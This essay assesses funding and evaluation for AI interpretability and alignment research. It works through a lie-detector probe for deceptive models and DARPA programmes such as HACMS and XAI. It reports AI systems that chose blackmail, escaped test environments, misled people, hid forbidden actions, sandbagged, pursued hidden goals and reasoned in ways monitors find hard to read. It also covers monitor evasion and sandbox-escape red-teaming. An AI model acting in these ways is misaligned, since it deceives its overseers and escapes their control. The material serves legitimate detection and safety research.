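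In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected to the planning method. He argued that asking how research will have an impact steers people away from the most important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford University makes the related claim that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products, although he too wants researchers to study important problems instead of toy ones.

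Newton and Darwin are again examples drawn only from successes. Another commenter replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, but neither of them gave a count to support their position.

DeepMind's team conceded that undirected work might produce the biggest breakthroughs and said that some of the field should pursue it. It argued that the next researcher to choose a direction should probably choose a pragmatic one, because too many people already follow their curiosity, but admitted that it found it hard to tell whether ambitious work was overcrowded. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the pragmatic side had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, so a few dozen people changing direction would alter the balance considerably.

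### Whether proxy tasks mislead

Any measure can stop tracking what it stands for once people optimise it. DeepMind's team gave the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception. The hidden-goal exercise had a similar flaw. The researchers had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good search tool could bring them close to solving it. The team recommends continually looking for ways in which the proxy could diverge from the North Star, and changing the proxy when it does.

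*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on a personal blog, objects to how the method compares projects. Interpretability work can show how a model works without improving a safety measure, or improve the measure without showing how the model works. Looking inside a network takes a lot of time and resources. If researchers must also outperform less demanding methods that never look inside, the projects that continue will be those that improved a measure, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. The essay's example is a technique that trains one language model to describe another's activations in words. The descriptions sound informative, but they can include thoughts that the activations do not contain, and nobody can trace which part of the activations led to which statement. The essay advises researchers to commit to one goal, either understanding models or improving the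 safety measure.

The worry about incentives is reasonable, but separating the two would leave the first group with no good way to find out when it was wrong. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. Feeling that one has understood something is therefore weak evidence of understanding. A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, researchers might predict that one small change to a prompt will stop a model deceiving its user. If the prediction is correct, it counts as progress even if a cheaper method could also have stopped the deception, as long as funders don't insist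 on comparing the two methods only by cost.

### Stokes's quadrants in the dispute

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that interpretability researchers are repeating an old dispute from the economics of innovation, with pragmatists in the role of applied scientists and the ambitious camp in the role of basic scientists. To resolve it, the paper follows Stokes in recommending that both camps move towards use-inspired basic research, which should produce solutions that generalise and knowledge of where they will and won't work. The paper predicts that both camps would innovate faster as a result.

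The Sonnet 4.5 case illustrates what that would mean in practice. A pragmatic team could stop once it had a direction that worked, but somebody else could try to explain why many of the other directions Lindsey's team tried stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it choose blackmail. The direction that did work might also have carried some concept of misbehaviour, in which case it would have caused part of the 8% instead of revealing it. DeepMind's team doubts this happened, but a good explanation of the mechanism would settle the question and help predict whether the method will work on the next model.

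The advice mainly affects which behaviour an ambitious team chooses to study. Completing a sentence with the right name is convenient to study because it is simple. How a model represents the belief that someone is testing it is much harder to study, but Anthropic's auditors could use the answer immediately. A team could still apply Gao's strict standards of explanation to one small part of that problem.

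This advice is sensible, but the claim that it will speed up innovation has much less support. Li and colleagues compared biomedical grants but could not isolate this kind of research, and nobody has compared interpretability teams that follow the advice with teams that don't.

### Judging research by the decisions it changes

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) judges research by its results instead of its motives. It defines interpretability work as actionable if the findings lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. It grades the work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well somebody has tested whether the action helps.

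Orgad and colleagues' checklist asks researchers to name a problem and an audience, propose an action, carry it out themselves, and show that it beats ordinary alternatives such as prompting or further training. Many methods would fail the last step. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, on which those alternatives often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. They also report that for 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer called the work insufficiently actionable. The figure is striking for a workshop on this subject, though it depends on what reviewers chose to mention.

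The definition includes a counterfactual, which makes it more demanding than counting citations. A release team that reads an interpretability report and then does what it had already planned has not acted on the report. It is hard to establish whether a team acted on a report, because someone has to record what the team intended before it saw the report.

Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work is essential, and one of their examples shows why a funder should be patient when applying their scales. A 2021 paper described certain layers of a language model as a memory that stores associations. It recommended no action, so it sits at the bottom of both scales, and a funder scoring papers that year would have ranked it low. Other researchers later used the idea to develop methods for editing individual facts in a model, which sit near the top. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize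 Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* also observes that explanations rarely influence real work, but it attributes this to unclear problem formulations and evaluation goals, and recommends fixing those before adding more methods.

### Anthropic's 2027 goal

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target for interpretability, which the reference site Longterm Wiki records as being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Unlike the Netflix contest, which had a numerical threshold, this goal as worded doesn't specify a list of problems or a detection rate. Anthropic and its critics could therefore disagree in 2027 about whether the same results met it. Anyone using the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, would also need to know which problems interpretability methods still couldn't reliably detect.

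Just before the deadline year began, the team changed its plans. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives much more weight to work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

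This is a retreat from full understanding but not necessarily from Amodei's goal, since detecting problems doesn't require a complete account of the network. The new priorities are closer to the wording of that goal than the old ones were. Lindsey's reasons come from recent events, which have made detection more urgent without changing the goal. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

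One of those reasons weakens part of DeepMind's advice. The Gemini shutdown case was easy because the model's confusion was obvious in its written reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's written reasoning, one of the easiest methods, is therefore becoming less reliable, and developers will depend more on methods that read activations directly.

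Anthropic is still developing such methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read out the concepts a model is using at its intermediate layers. The earlier version averaged over many positions in the text, some of them very noisy. The new one groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. This work develops a new method with a clear use, so it fits the ICML paper's advice quite well.

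Two leading industrial teams have moved toward the pragmatic approach within about a year of each other. This is some evidence that the approach suits AI companies, which have new models to examine and incidents to explain. It is weaker evidence about what a university group should do, which may be better placed to spend five years on a question that no model release depends on.

### What the quadrant leaves open

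Few people in this dispute thought they had to choose between usefulness and understanding. Gao wants deep understanding because he expects safety to depend on it. DeepMind's team also values understanding, but asks researchers to prove they have it. Both could place their best work in Pasteur's quadrant without changing their plans, so at this level the quadrant mostly relabels their disagreement without clarifying it.

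DeepMind's team and Gao's supporter disagree about how long to wait for results. The team wants them within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five, while the supporter would accept a decade of work that looks limited for most of that time. The quadrant has no axis for time. It also doesn't show whether knowledge of today's models will apply to later ones, which matters most in choosing between the two positions.

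Researchers could gather evidence on this each time a company releases a model. They could apply the methods that did best on the previous model's proxy tasks, unchanged, and see whether the ranking holds. They could also check whether circuits and other explanations of the earlier model still make correct predictions about the new one. If simple methods kept their lead from one generation to the next, the case for the pragmatic approach would be much stronger. If they failed while the deeper explanations held, funders would have a good reason to support ambitious work for longer, even if it still scored zero on its strictest tests.

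## The Heilmeier questions, answered for one alignment proposal

A team that wanted to run such tests would first have to persuade someone to fund them. DARPA has asked much the same Heilmeier questions about its proposed programmes since the 1970s.

George Heilmeier, the electrical engineer who introduced the questions, demonstrated the first working liquid crystal display at RCA and ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. In an interview with DARPA (2007), he recalled that some of his predecessors had stopped reading the orders they had to sign to release the agency's money. A visitor from a university told him that his job was to get the money to researchers and not to ask about results. He said AI researchers expected funds without proposals and wrote no reports he could use to judge their progress.

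Heilmeier gave the AI researchers practical problems, such as identifying a Morse code operator from the way the person tapped the key and automating the reading of sonar traces that Navy specialists judged by eye. In return, DARPA kept funding their basic research. He remembered both projects as reasonably successful, but other accounts suggest more conflict. In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991), Newell, a leading AI researcher, described Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI research, especially on speech recognition. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, DARPA had begun to move away from basic research under the previous director, and Heilmeier continued the change.

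### What each question screens out

DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions, paraphrased here.

| Question | What it screens out |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon? | Aims that turn out to be vague without the technical terms |
| How do people do it now, and where does that fall short? | Work that ignores a cheaper or better method |
| What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? | Important problems with no new idea for solving them |
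| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | Results that nobody would use |
| What are the risks? | Plans that depend on an assumption nobody has examined |
| How much will it cost? | Benefits too small for the price |
| How long will it take? | Results that would arrive too late |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Projects that nobody could ever call a failure |

The wording of the Heilmeier questions varies. Heilmeier himself asked what difference success would make to national security and whether the proposer had a plan to reduce the risks. *George H. Heilmeier* (Cheung and Howell, 2017) lists nine questions, one of which covers payoffs as well as risks. The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?* describes questions that other agencies have added. The US intelligence agencies' equivalent of DARPA asks how people might misunderstand or misuse a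 programme, and the health equivalent also asks how to ensure fair access.

There is little evidence on whether the questions improve research. When the interviewer asked Heilmeier how many projects had survived the questions, he couldn't remember. He said it would be better to ask how many had changed, but gave no figure for that either.

### The answers that come easily

Suppose a team proposes a probe that reads a language model's internal activity and flags answers the model represents as false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built probes of this kind in *Telling FIBS*, so the team can answer most of the questions from real results.

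The aim is to warn a company when its AI system tells someone something that the system itself takes to be false. To state this without jargon, the team has to say what "takes to be false" means. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool; the model says it when it isn't under pressure to say otherwise; or the model's training required it to absorb the fact. They leave out intent to deceive and statements that are true but misleading, so the probe would miss some of what most people call deception.

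Companies now mostly use other language models to monitor what a system writes and does. This is expensive, and it often depends on the system reasoning honestly in writing. It also cannot work when an honest system and a lying one write the same words. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely, and a probe could tell the denials apart almost perfectly.

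However, the second question also brings up an alternative that takes fewer resources. Researchers can ask a model whether it answered truthfully and measure how strongly its response favors yes or no. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median result was about as good as the main probe's. A team proposing a probe only for hidden goals would have to explain why it justifies the extra resources.

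The approach is new mainly in its scale. Earlier researchers usually trained simple probes on a narrow kind of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 labelled transcripts of 28 kinds and trained probes that combine information from many layers and words. After each answer or action, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and supply the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They use the difference between the probe's two scores as the warning signal.

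They tried this on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task while doing ordinary work. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe for one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspect steps than a strong language model reading the transcript. Performance was still rising when they ran out of training data, which is good reason to expect a bigger project to do better.

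The question "Who cares?" is also fairly easy to answer, since AI agents have recently escaped test environments and misled people. The difference the probe would make depends on how a company responds to its flags, so the team should find out before starting whether a flag could stop an agent or delay a release.

The risks take longer to set out, but researchers have already found several.

- Deception takes different forms. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single universal probe improved detection only slightly, while matching probes to particular kinds of deception could have improved it about three times as much.
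- Training data can mislead a probe. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained only on cases where the model complied scored near zero on deceptive ones, meaning that they ranked almost every case the wrong way round. Adding deceptive cases to the training data fixed this.
- A model's apparent beliefs can depend on whom it is talking to. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of the same denials to users of the free service, perhaps because the model did not "believe" it had the goal there.

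The answer to the extra question about misuse is that a developer could train a model until the probe stopped raising flags, then present the lack of flags as proof that the model is honest.

The cost and time for a first version are easy to estimate because Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their data and probes. A plausible guess is three researchers for nine months. The time until a company can rely on the probe is much harder to estimate because it depends on the final exam.

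### Setting the final exam

The team can already use the tests with agents as a midterm exam. Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. The best probe reached 98.7% on one set of these tests, but this doesn't show how the probe would perform when deception is rare.

Suppose a company's model gives 1,000,000 answers a day, of which 10 are deceptive, and the probe detects 95% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones.

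correct flags = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false flags = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

So the probe raises about 10,000 flags a day, of which about 10, or one in a thousand, are correct. Judging a flag without accounting for the rarity of real cases is what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

An honest exam should therefore start from the share of flags that must be correct, and work back to a false-alarm rate. If that share is p, then

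highest false-alarm rate = 9.5 × (1 − p) / (p × 999,990)

| Share of flags that must be correct | Flags a day | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95 | 1 in about 11,700 |
| Half | 19 | 1 in about 105,000 |
| 9 in 10 | 11 | 1 in about 950,000 |

For half its flags to be correct, the probe would need a false alarm rate about a thousand times lower than the 1% that researchers often report. This calculation assumes that the probe would still catch 95% of deceptive answers at the stricter setting, which is unlikely. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of falsification cases at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

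The share of the illustrative probe's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common deception is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical behaviour, assumes that 8% of cases are bad, based on the share of user requests that are malicious. At that rate, about 89% of the probe's flags would be correct. A proposal should therefore state the rate it assumes and where the figure came from.

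A probe with 1% false alarms could still be worth having. If the company's staff can check 100 answers a day and choose them at random, they will find a deceptive one about every 1,000 days. If they instead check 100 answers a day that the probe has flagged, they will find one about every 10 or 11 days. That may be soon enough to learn whether a model ever deceives people, but it is far too slow to block each deceptive answer before it does harm. The team has to choose between these aims before it can set a pass mark.

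The company could also have a more expensive monitor check the 10,000 flags, which are only 1% of the day's answers. If that monitor caught 90% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, staff would have about 109 flags to examine, of which eight or nine would be correct. But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. A second monitor would not help with the hidden-goal denials, because a monitor that reads the words would find no evidence in them.

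### Grading it without an answer key

Success was much easier to test in Heilmeier's favourite programme. DARPA wanted an aircraft that radar could hardly detect, even if it flew less well. Engineers can measure how strongly an aircraft reflects radar, so they could tell whether the design had worked. The probe is harder to test because nobody knows which 10 of the million answers are deceptive.

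The team can still estimate the false-alarm rate by running the probe on a million ordinary answers and counting the flags. If there are 95, the rate cannot be much above 95 in a million, whichever flags are correct. This is better than using labelled examples, because labels contain errors. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, or about 1 in 135. Labels that accurate are very good for training a probe but useless for checking a false-alarm rate of 1 in 105,000.

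Measuring the share of deceptive answers that the probe catches is much harder, because the team needs examples that it knows are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the lack of such examples is the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be reacting to the name. A model that lies when told to play a villain may be following instructions. A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so its false statement is sincere.

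Smith and colleagues consider several ways round this, including looking for falsehoods instead of deceptive intent and deliberately training models to deceive. They think these help but expect none to be enough alone. For example, the developers of one hidden-goal model had trained it to do badly at maths on purpose and deny it, and the probe did little better than chance on its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues found evidence that the model did not necessarily believe it had this goal. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%.

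Their explanation is reasonable, but a team that can change which answers count as lies after each bad result will never fail. In a fair final exam, another group would train the deceptive models and establish what they believe before anyone runs the probe. The probe would then have to catch, say, 80% of the models' lies at a threshold that flags at most 95 in a million ordinary answers. Passing would still not show that the probe catches lies that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

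### What AI safety funders ask

Funders of AI safety research ask applicants for some of the same information, but they often answer a few of the Heilmeier questions themselves. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical proposals from the funder now known as Coefficient Giving, describes 21 research areas. For each, it explains why the work matters, what a proposal must include and what would make it more attractive, with examples of projects. It stars the areas the funder favours most and says that the others face a higher bar. Applicants therefore have less need to answer the Heilmeier question "Who cares?" in their proposals.

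In some areas, the call also specifies much of the exam. For research on controlling untrustworthy models, one team must design the safeguards and another must try to get past them. Open Philanthropy compares using deliberately corrupted models to a "challenge trial", in which medical researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The team with the probe could use such models, but it would face the problems that Smith and colleagues describe.

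Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) treats the exam as a subject for research. It asks what evidence would justify relying on a lie detector in a safety case, what evidence would show that it was too unreliable, and how to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in tests. This approach is probably better for the probe, because good answers would help everyone who builds a detector.

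On the forum LessWrong, *The Heilmeier Questions* proposes a different list of questions for people choosing their own projects. It replaces the question about novelty with one about why nobody has solved the problem already, and the question about the project's cost with one about what similar projects cost. Its last question is what the researcher would learn if the method failed. The new list doesn't ask how to test for success, which is a mistake. A commenter pointed out that being unable to think of such a test is a very bad sign for a project.

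### Exploratory projects

The questions favour projects whose end result someone can describe in advance. Bell's physicists could not have described the transistor in 1945. Heilmeier thought his focus on a few major goals, such as the stealth aircraft, may have taken time he should have given to computer science, where researchers still had inventions to make and needed more time to make them.

But an exam can test what researchers learn from a project instead of what they build. Bell's group, for example, could have set out to explain why its first amplifier design had failed. An alignment researcher could spend six months studying why a probe catches a model's lies to one kind of customer but misses its lies to another. For her final exam, she would predict whether the probe will work with customers she has not tested. She would pass if she predicted correctly, even if the probe failed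 with most of them.

Such exams are easy to make too lenient, because almost any experiment teaches somebody something. The researcher should write down beforehand which results would change her plans, and how. According to the Learning Agency, Christian Macedonia, a former DARPA programme manager, suggested that proposers should be able to argue that their programme is exempt from the questions. Few exploratory alignment projects should need an exemption, since a researcher who cannot say what she might learn in six months will also find it hard to choose her first experiment.

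## Two DARPA programmes: verified software and explainable AI

The Heilmeier questions help DARPA decide whether to start a programme. After that, the programme manager makes most of the decisions, and can make them well only if someone can tell a good result from a bad one. DARPA's programme on verified software, HACMS, had a clear way to do this from its first weeks, whereas the people working on its explainable AI programme, XAI, spent much of its four years looking for one.

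### The ARPA model at DARPA

DARPA hires programme managers from universities, companies and other parts of government, usually for three to five years. A manager proposes a programme, persuades the agency's leaders to pay for it, then chooses the teams and divides the money between them. DARPA runs no laboratories, so the teams stay at their own universities and companies. Because managers leave soon, they have good reason to get results quickly and little to gain from protecting a failing project. But a programme can outlast its first manager. David Gunning created XAI and left in 2019, about halfway through, and Matt Turek ran the rest.

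A manager usually splits the problem into technical areas. For example, one set of teams might build tools while another works on how to test them. Several teams may compete in the same area with different methods. The work runs in phases, each with its own targets. At the end of each phase the manager makes a go or no-go decision, and may extend a team's contract, change its task or end its funding. Many programmes also pay an independent evaluator to test the results, because teams tend to be optimistic about their own.

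Managers also influence research by introducing researchers to each other. Fuchs (2010), in *Rethinking the role of the state in technology development*, studied DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office between 1992 and 2008 and argued that the state can steer technology by changing which researchers are connected. For example, a manager who visits chip designers at one university and laser physicists at another may realise that they need each other's results, and can fund both to work on a shared problem. Some observers thought DARPA had in effect died under Tony Tether, its director from 2001 to 2009. Fuchs replied that they had looked at its culture and formal structure but missed the informal practices that lasted among its managers. In a magazine essay, *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, Fuchs calls the approach "bottom-up governance" and contrasts it with senior officials choosing winners.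 Bonvillian, in *The DARPA Model*, also stresses connections between institutions, but thinks DARPA is unusual in combining them with small, close-knit teams, or "great groups". Both accounts draw on DARPA's own history, so they are stronger evidence of how the model works there than of whether it would work elsewhere.

### HACMS: software with machine-checked proofs

Attackers often break into a computer by exploiting a programming mistake. Suppose a drone's software reserves 64 bytes of memory for each radio message but never checks the message's length. An attacker can send 200 bytes, and the extra 136 will overwrite whatever comes next in memory, possibly including instructions that the drone is about to run. A tester could try thousands of messages without finding the mistake, whereas a proof covers every possible message. The programmer states the required property,

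for every message, and every position i that the program writes to: 0 ≤ i < 64

and proves it from the program's code. A separate program then checks each step of the proof. Computer scientists call such techniques formal methods.

For decades these techniques worked only on software too simple to be useful. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives several reasons why this changed, including faster computers and better automatic solvers. On the same 2011 computer, the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, while the best from 2011 took about 40 seconds. Researchers had also completed two substantial pieces of verified software, the operating system core seL4 and the compiler CompCert, which translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who each managed HACMS at some point, say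 these two were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it.

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) ran in three 18-month phases, and its teams worked on pairs of vehicles. The Air Team, for instance, had a small quadcopter, whose open-source software every researcher in the programme could study, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots. Researchers tried their tools on the quadcopter first, and people with access to the helicopter then applied them to it. A red team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before the researchers changed anything, and again as the programme went on.

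| Stage | What the attackers had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | Six weeks with the vehicles, source code and documents | They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took over the quadcopter in flight |
| Phase 1 | Six weeks with the new quadcopter's source code and design documents | They could not break in remotely |
| Phase 2 | Six weeks with the source code, plus full control of one section of the onboard computer | They could not break in remotely, get out of that section or disrupt either aircraft's flight |
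| Phase 3 | Malware that a maintenance worker had loaded or that came inside a camera | The helicopter stayed within its permitted area |

In phase 1 the Air Team rewrote much of the quadcopter's flight and communication software in Ivory, a new language that rules out certain memory errors. The team proved that the software had no such errors and that it would ignore any message without the right credentials and format. It also proved that any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually affect the motors. This last proof matters because a drone that ignored every message would be secure but useless. The new software had about 80,000 lines and kept almost all the original functions.

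Phase 2 dealt with a more realistic problem, since engineers can rarely replace all the software on a vehicle. The team left a camera program and the Linux operating system beneath it unverified, and used seL4 to separate them from the security-critical software. The red team got complete control of the Linux side. In one test, the red team attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera program without affecting the flight. The helicopter flew 18 months ahead of schedule, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

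This is unusually good evidence by the standards of research programmes. The attackers knew the whole design, and they had already beaten the original vehicles in the same six weeks. However, HACMS had no comparison vehicle that programmers had rewritten just as carefully without proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, so simply requiring credentials might have stopped the first attack. The Linux test is more convincing, because credentials don't help once an attacker is on board.

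The seL4 team spent about two person-years designing and writing 10,000 lines of code, 11 more proving them correct with 480,000 lines of proof, and another nine improving its tools. CompCert took only three person-years in all. Fisher and colleagues think this is partly because correctness is easier to state for a compiler, whose output must behave like the program it was given. The correct behaviour of an operating system's core takes longer to describe. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, which reduces the labour, but people still have to decide what to prove.

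A proof also depends on its assumptions. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct, and no proof could stop an enemy from jamming the radio. In 2011, researchers tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its description of the hardware.

The red team could show that the vehicles resisted attack, but not that anyone would adopt the methods. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start requiring proofs and that contractors would then apply the same skills to civilian products such as pacemakers. Years later, DARPA was still pressing the armed forces to use its tools more (Albon, 2025, *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*).

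Alignment researchers could borrow the arrangement from phase 2 by treating a language model like the camera program and proving things about the software around it. They cannot prove that the model will do what its user intends, because nobody has written that property down precisely, but they might prove, for example, that an AI agent can send data out only through a channel that a monitor checks. The British funding agency ARIA later built on HACMS in its Safeguarded AI programme. The quadcopter could fly without its camera program, but a company runs an AI agent because it wants the agent's output. If the agent writes subtly harmful code and the company uses it, even a perfect barrier around the agent will not prevent the harm.

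### XAI: working out what a good explanation is

DARPA launched XAI in May 2017, when the most accurate machine-learning systems seemed to be the hardest to understand. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give the example of an intelligence analyst whose software recommends an activity for further investigation. The analyst needs to know why the software recommended it before deciding whether to pursue it. XAI aimed to help such users understand AI systems, manage them, and trust them only as far as they should.

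Eleven teams developed explainable systems. Some altered neural networks to learn more understandable features, and some used more structured models. Others treated a system as a black box and inferred an approximate explanation from its inputs and outputs. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

The plan was to judge explanations by their effect on users. Researchers would measure users' satisfaction, understanding of the system and task performance, and whether they trusted the system appropriately. They would test the explainable system with full, partial and no explanations, and compare it with a standard system that could not explain itself. They needed this comparison because making a system explainable might make it less accurate, so users could do worse overall even if the explanations helped.

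These measures can conflict. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A fluent explanation might persuade the analyst to accept all 100, and she might rate it highly. An explanation she liked less would be far more useful if it made her doubt the 10 wrong ones.

XAI's teams ran studies with about 12,700 participants, of whom 10,800 took part unsupervised. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* summarised the results in 2021. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they helped more when the AI was wrong. Explanations that took too much effort to interpret could make performance worse.

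In one of these studies, radiologists looked at examples that explained how a system diagnosed collapsed lungs. They could then predict the system's answer better than they could diagnose the condition themselves. So people can learn how a system behaves without learning whether it is right. In another project, a person using an XAI tool identified deliberately corrupted image classifiers better than the automated methods of the time did.

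DARPA had planned for every team to use one of two common test problems in the second phase. The managers then decided they would learn more from a wide range of problems, but this variety made it much harder to rank the teams' methods. The Naval Research Laboratory developed a scoring system, but the system measured how well each team had designed its user study. The psychology team was also supposed to build a computational model of explanation and check it against the other teams' results. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead.

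When XAI ended in 2021, its managers concluded that careful user studies were essential and that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. They also had some evidence that training a system to explain itself can make it more accurate, though they had originally assumed a trade-off between explainability and accuracy. But they thought researchers still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works.

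Even good measures of this kind would not be enough for alignment. An explanation may improve a user's performance even if it misdescribes what happens inside the system. That may not matter much to someone sorting videos, but alignment researchers worry about systems that behave well in ordinary cases while having harmful goals, and users' performance on those cases would not reveal such a system.

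### Why HACMS had clearer results

HACMS's red team could show that a quadcopter was insecure by taking it over. Nobody needed a theory of security or had to know in advance which attack would work. XAI had no comparable test, so when users liked an explanation that did not improve their work, researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the explanation had failed.

The maturity of the two fields may explain as much of the difference. When HACMS began, researchers had worked on formal methods for decades and had already produced seL4 and CompCert. DARPA planned XAI in 2015, only a few years after deep learning's first major successes, and the methods for explaining deep learning were newer still. A good explanation is also harder to define than a memory error, because it depends on who the explanation is for. One that helps a programmer may be useless to a pilot. DARPA had also limited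 HACMS to threats that proofs had some chance of stopping.

Two programmes are not enough to separate these explanations, partly because agreeing on a test is one of the ways a field matures. DARPA's stealth aircraft also had a clear test, but it is one of the agency's best-known successes, so it is only weak evidence that the test matters. A good test also doesn't guarantee progress. Without seL4, the red team might have won every time, and DARPA would have found out sooner that the approach was not ready.

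That would still have been very useful to a programme manager. A funder of alignment research who cannot say what would count as success should probably fund a few teams to work on measurement before funding eleven to build things.

### DARPA's AI safety work since XAI

In the same 2021 presentation, Turek discussed how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer, such as choices in which every option does serious harm. He proposed giving the same scenarios to an AI system and a group of trusted people, then measuring how closely the system's pattern of decisions matches theirs. This avoids having to define a good decision and allows for disagreement within the group. But it depends on the group's judgement, so it would be much less useful for systems that act in situations people do not understand.

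The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, together with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing and standards. As Breaking Defense reported, the plan warned that technologists often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

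The AI Forge programme held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. In June it published a list of 15 research challenges (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026). The list defines AI control as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, which is close to alignment research. Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working properly under deliberate attack. According to NSF, many of the most important AI problems for national security get too little attention because they have no immediate commercial use. This applies more to needs such as keeping an agent from leaking data between classification levels than to interpretability in general, which leading companies already study.

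Marge, the programme's manager, told universities in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026) to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the forum through which universities apply. Each university may submit one five-page proposal per round. A Governing Council invites some teams to a pitch day, chooses the winners, and sees a demonstration of their results at the end. In late August 2026, the site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

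AI Forge gives a DARPA manager much less say over topics and projects than the usual ARPA model does. Companies and agencies agreed on the topics, and a council picks the projects. Its awards last 12 months, whereas HACMS's first verified quadcopter took 16 months and seL4 took far longer. Universities can apply again about every six months, and DARPA plans to revise the challenges equally often. This schedule suits a field that changes quickly, but a team funded for one year has little reason to start anything that needs years of groundwork.

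Some of the challenges could have a test like the one HACMS used. One challenge is to build provably secure sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do) whose security comes from their design. A red team with full knowledge of how the sandbox works could take control of an agent inside it and try to get out.

The interpretability challenges are closer to XAI, and DARPA warns that automated explanations can be "fluent but unfaithful". However, DARPA also asks for methods that let operators predict what a model will do, and an evaluator can score predictions. The evaluator could ask operators to predict the model's behaviour in situations new to them, giving only some of them the new tool. The test should include situations where a plausible but false explanation would lead to the wrong prediction, because otherwise a fluent explanation could pass as easily as an accurate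 one.

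## ARPA-E: what measurement shows about ARPA-style funding

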